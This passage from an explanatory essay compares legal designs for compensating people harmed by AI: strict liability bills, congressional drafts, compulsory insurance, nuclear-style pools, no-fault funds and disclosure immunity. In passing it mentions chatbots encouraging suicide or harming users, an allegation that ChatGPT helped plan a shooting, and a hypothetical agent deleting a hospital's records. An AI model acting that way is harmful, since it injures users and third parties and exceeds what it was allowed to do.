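Deaths and injuries count whether they happen in one event or add up over 12 months across a developer's models, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't combine separate incidents.

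In the worked example, the bill would apply if all 500 losers suffered serious physical injuries, but not if 499 did. If they lost only property, their $150 million in losses would be far below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would also be hard to prove. A parent whose child died after confiding in a chatbot would apparently have to show that the developer's models had killed at least 99 other people within a year. The parent could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, with the usual difficulties.

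The threshold would give a company a strong reason to stay below it. In the worked example, $30 million of safeguards cut the number of losers from 500 to 200. If the losses were injuries, the safeguards would reduce the company's strict liability from $150 million to zero. But the remaining 200 people would have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the bill would give the company no further reason to protect them.

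Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to consider whether a risky product is worth releasing at all. With the safeguards in place, 200 people still lose $60 million. A company that only has to take reasonable care would probably owe them nothing, but a strictly liable company would have to count the $60 million as a cost.

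The usual objection is that companies would abandon useful products, because most of the benefit goes to users. If a company earns $50 million from a product but safeguards and claims cost $90 million, it may withdraw the product even though it is worth $200 million to users. The company could avoid this by charging each user $4 more, which would still leave them $16 better off than without it. The objection is strongest where the developer can't charge the people who benefit, as when it lets anyone use a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model bill would make such a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

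The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developers of large AI models. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, warn that treating all AI as dangerous would stifle innovation. This is a good argument against strict liability for every chatbot, but a weaker one against a bill limited to catastrophes.

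### Bills in Congress

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent working for someone else deleted a hospital's records, the rule might help the hospital. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is a user, not a third party, so the rule might not help the teenager's family.

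Maloy is the draft's only Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could still pass stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

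Other bills would still require proof of a defect but would settle whether AI is a product. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where someone else has substantially altered the model. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill, in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. That matters to families whose children have already died, although companies can fairly object to new rules for past conduct.

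### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $2 billion, so its expected payment is only $20 million. That is too little to make it as careful as it should be, and if the damage occurred, most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

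Legislators deal with a smaller version of this problem by requiring drivers to carry insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with a limit of €2 million for deaths and injuries, but the European Commission never proposed such a law. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also argued for requiring AI developers to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill does not require it.

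Insurance ensures that a victim who wins a claim gets paid, up to the policy's limit. It doesn't change what the victim has to prove. If the law requires proof of carelessness, the insurer can demand it just as the company would.

The insurance industry is developing both exclusions and cover for claims involving AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London. The policy pays some claims that arise when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so it may not cover a chatbot that performed badly from the start. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance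 for AI agents with audits.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains part of this pattern. Private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure, and large insurers are already piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. But thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault can produce thousands of claims at once. When that happens, an insurer can't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims.

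The amount of insurance available to the largest AI companies is also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy disputed the figure. That would pay compensation for 30 deaths at $10 million each, and it is a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle with authors. If no insurer would sell much more cover, a legal duty to buy it would either be meaningless or stop development altogether.

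Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. An insurer can counter this by charging risky customers more or refusing to cover them. But Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Insurers compete for customers who dislike inspections, and a safer customer may switch to a cheaper rival.

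### The British rule for driverless cars

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gets money to victims before anyone settles who was at fault. If an approved driverless car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay anyone who is hurt, including people inside the car. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

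The victim has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. The law covers death, injury and most damage to other property. An insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and can refuse to pay an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

Suppose a driverless car injures a pedestrian, causing £300,000 in losses. The insurer pays the pedestrian, then claims that sum from the manufacturer. If the insurer can't prove a defect, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to its customers, but the pedestrian keeps the money either way. The insurer is also better placed than a pedestrian to pursue a claim against the manufacturer, because it can hire experts once and use their findings in many claims.

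This arrangement preserves much of the incentive to build safe cars. A manufacturer still pays for proven defects, and an insurer can charge more for a model that crashes often. But the Act doesn't define what it means for a car to cause an accident. If a driverless car correctly swerves around a child and hits a parked van, courts may have to decide whether the rule applies. The government plans to bring the rest of its system for driverless cars into force in 2027, so there is hardly any record of claims yet.

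The rule would be hard to apply to chatbots. Car owners already need insurance, and a crash leaves physical evidence of what hit whom. With chatbots, the main dispute is whether the chatbot caused the harm, and an insurer would have to settle that before paying.

### Sharing the cost of a disaster

Some accidents could cost more than any one company or insurer can pay. The United States has dealt with this for nuclear power since 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost into layers.

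| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurance of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all large American reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs |
| Above both | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No set amount |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers come to roughly $16 billion. An owner pays at most about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the second layer would take several years. The government last adjusted the contribution per reactor for inflation in 2023, and the $500 million has applied since 2024. Congress also extended the law in 2024, through 2065.

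In the most serious accidents, nuclear companies give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly started paying the living expenses of families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the first layer, and no accident has yet required the second.

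Under the US nuclear liability system, each reactor owner may have to pay for another owner's accident, which gives all of them a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own inspection body. The limit on total payments weakens this incentive, because companies don't have to pay for damage above it. Compensation for the Fukushima accident in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the US limit.

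Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, has argued for borrowing parts of this system for AI catastrophes. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so six developers would each have to contribute about $2.6 billion to match the second nuclear layer. They may also resist paying for a competitor that took more risks, or use joint inspections to keep out new companies. Such a pool suits a sudden disaster with a clear source. It would do little for people harmed one at a time by different chatbots, because their claims would rarely exhaust the first layer.

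### No-fault funds

A no-fault scheme pays injured people whether or not anyone did wrong. Researchers have proposed several versions for AI, which differ mainly in who pays.

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran proposes that governments pay people harmed by AI systems being tested in *regulatory sandboxes*, programmes in which companies test products under supervision and with some rules relaxed. If the government has suspended a safety rule, a victim can't use the company's failure to follow it as proof of carelessness. Tran argues that the government should share the cost because it helps create the risk by designing and supervising the test. Most sandboxes currently leave the company responsible, and Utah's law expressly rules out any claim against the state.

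This proposal fits the compensation view well. If it also covered the government's own tests, it would help the family wrongly accused in a benefits office's pilot programme. It is less clear why taxpayers should pay when a rich company tests a commercial product. In the 2026 paper, Tran asks whether public money should support private risks in fields that don't clearly provide public goods. Tran also accepts that there is no clear evidence so far that liability rules have held back AI innovation, which weakens the argument that companies need relief from them.

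Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a compensation fund modelled on the schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. The AI industry would pay at least part of the cost. The fund would pay people who can't get compensation in court because nobody could have foreseen the AI system's failure, or because a lawsuit would be too complex and expensive. They suggest making contributions compulsory, since otherwise the least reliable companies would be the keenest to join. Collecting contributions before accidents happen would make money available sooner, but the fund might charge companies too much if there are few accidents.

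Erdélyi and Erdélyi combine the fund with a change that would make some lawsuits harder to win. When a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss, as in Learned Hand's formula, they would have it also count AI's social usefulness in the company's favor. That makes sense if the precaution would make the product less useful. But if a company could add a cheap alert for users in crisis to its chatbot without losing any of the chatbot's benefits, those benefits would not excuse leaving it out.

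In 2018, the legal scholar Tracy Pearl proposed a fund for people hurt in driverless car crashes. Buyers and sellers of the cars would pay for it through a sales tax. Victims could choose either to sue or to claim from the fund, which would pay full compensation for injuries and deaths. Manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in programmes to improve their designs.

South Africa's government proposed an AI insurance superfund in a draft national policy in April 2026. The fund would have compensated people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was responsible. The minister withdrew the draft later that month after journalists found that some of the works in its reference list didn't exist.

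A no-fault fund still has to decide whether AI caused the harm. This is easy for a crash or a documented false accusation, but not for a suicide. Suppose, as before, that a chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, causing 720 of about 72,000 deaths a year. A fund that paid $250,000 for every death would spend $18 billion, and 99% of it would go to families whose loss had other causes. The fund could instead copy the vaccine programme's injury table. For example, it might presume a link if, in logs from the week before the death, a chatbot had encouraged the user to attempt suicide. This rule would be easy to apply but would miss users whom a chatbot harmed more gradually.

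Funds also tend to pay less than a successful lawsuit. New Zealand has had a general no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974. It pays up to 80% of lost earnings, and in return injured people usually can't sue for compensation. It generally doesn't cover psychological harm without a physical injury, so it would be a poor model for compensating people who became psychotic while using a chatbot.

### What a fund would cost in the worked example

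A fund with overhead equal to 10% of payouts would spend $165 million to pay the 500 losers their $150 million. Each of the ten million users would contribute $16.50 and keep $3.50 of their $20 gain. If every loser had to go to court and half the money went to overhead, paying them in full would cost $300 million. That is $30 per user, $10 more than each gains, so the users would be better off without the system.

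These figures depend on several assumptions:

- All 500 people claim and receive exactly $300,000.
- Nobody else gets paid.
- The company can collect the same amount from every user without losing any of them.
- The number of people harmed is the same under both systems.

An overhead of 10% is at the low end for real schemes, but users could still afford the 25% overhead of the second Robodebt settlement. Paying people who don't qualify is a greater danger. With 10% overhead, the fund's costs would exceed the users' gains if it paid more than 606 people. In the Dutch childcare scheme, about 46% of recipients reportedly may not have qualified. At that error rate, the fund would pay about 920 people and cost just over $300 million, as much as going to court.

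In practice, litigation would usually cost less than $300 million, but only because many people would never sue or would lose. If 100 of the 500 people won full compensation, it would cost $60 million, and the other 400 would get nothing. A company might prefer litigation to a fund that charged it $165 million, so an industry fund probably has to be compulsory.

### Whether a fund makes companies careless

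The main objection to no-fault schemes is that companies will take less care if a fund pays for the harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that such schemes have this effect. Suppose the company in the worked example is one of ten similar companies that share a fund's costs equally. If it spends $30 million on safeguards, payouts fall by $90 million and the fund saves $99 million, including overhead. But the company's own contribution falls by only $9.9 million, so it would save money by skipping the safeguards.

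Evidence on how older no-fault schemes affect safety is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose in American states that restricted lawsuits between drivers as part of no-fault insurance. David Loughran (2001) found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Insurance for workplace injuries is a more encouraging precedent. American employers pay for this insurance, which compensates workers whether or not the employer was careless, and larger employers pay more if their workers get hurt more often. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) estimated that without it, the rate of workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher.

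This suggests that how a fund collects money matters more than whether victims have to prove fault. If each company's contribution reflected the harm it was likely to cause, installing the $30 million safeguards would save the company the whole $99 million, so it would have a strong reason to install them.

Risk-based contributions are hard to set for a new AI model because severe harms are rare. A company that causes an average of one severe injury a year will cause none in 37% of years, and a company twice as dangerous will cause none in 14%. A single year without injuries is therefore weak evidence of which company is safer. The fund would need to rely on audits and near misses as well as claims, which would give companies a reason to hide their near misses.

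The fund could also pay victims first and then recover the money from careless companies. In the ten-company example, suppose it could reclaim the $90 million of payouts that the safeguards would have prevented. Even if contributions were equal, a company would gain by installing the safeguards if it thought its chance of having to repay was at least about one in four. The fund would need good investigators and access to the company's records, but it could bring one case instead of 500.

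Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that recovering money from careless companies makes a scheme slower and more expensive. Harmed people wait longer if the investigation comes before the payment. Under an arrangement like the British one, they are paid first, and only the insurer or the fund has to wait. Recovering the money still involves legal costs, so the fund should pursue only companies that it has good reason to think were careless.

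Tran also replies that paying victims and deterring carelessness are separate goals. A government can compensate people through a fund and use fines or safety rules to keep companies careful. Regulators can also use records of claims to see which products keep hurting people. This works only if the government enforces the rules and publishes the records. If a fund pays claims quietly, a dangerous product could stay hidden for longer than it would with public trials.

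### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some American politicians want to protect developers from lawsuits instead. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. A developer would be immune from many civil claims over errors if it published technical information about how the model works, where it fails and how it is supposed to behave. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or broke the disclosure rules. Congress has not passed the bill.

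An injured patient could still sue a doctor who relied on bad advice from an AI system. This gives doctors a reason to check what the system tells them, and disclosure would help them do so. But if the doctor acted reasonably, the patient might get nothing, even if the developer could have fixed the error cheaply. The bill also offers no help to people who ask a chatbot for medical advice without involving a doctor.

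SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-approved private bodies audit and certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries and damage. The bill stalled that year. Its supporters hoped that clear standards would reward safe companies, but auditors who depend on developers for business may be reluctant to fail them.

A federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That could end claims like those of the Florida State University victims' families, who allege that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the shooting. They could still sue the accused gunman, but he is unlikely to have the money to compensate them.

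In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected liability exemptions for AI companies, telling a House committee that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported a similar refusal to let the government act as a liability shield.

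The administration has shown more interest in limited protection for companies that report problems. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, a White House task force asked agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Leniency over fines is much easier to defend than immunity from victims' claims, because it could encourage companies to disclose incidents without taking compensation away from anyone.

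The vaccine programme and the Price-Anderson Act also protect companies from some lawsuits or large claims, but both give victims another source of money. A bill that offers only disclosure replaces injured people's right to compensation with information. That could be acceptable on the net-benefit view if the disclosure prevented enough harm. Defenders of compensation would reject such a bill unless it included a fund.

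### Which design suits which harm

| Design | Who pays | What the claimant must show | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophes | The developer | That a model caused the harm and the total passes the threshold | A large disaster that the developer can afford to pay for |
| Liability to third parties, as in the SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | That a model's unintended action caused the harm | Damage that AI agents do to outsiders |
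| Compulsory insurance | The company's insurer | Whatever liability law already requires | Moderate, measurable losses caused by companies that might go bankrupt |
| Insurer pays first | The insurer, then whoever was responsible | That the machine caused the accident | Crashes of driverless cars, and perhaps of delivery robots and drones |
| Layered industry pool | One company's insurer, then all developers | Usually only that the accident caused the loss | Rare disasters too large for one company |
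| No-fault fund paid by companies | AI companies, according to risk | That AI caused the harm, or facts from which the fund presumes it did | Many similar losses with good records, such as noise in homes near data centres |
| No-fault fund paid by the state | Taxpayers | That a government system or supervised test caused the harm | False accusations of fraud and injuries in pilot programmes |
| Immunity for disclosure or audits | The victim, or the professional who used the AI | Recklessness, or a breach of the conditions for immunity | Errors that a doctor or lawyer can reasonably catch |
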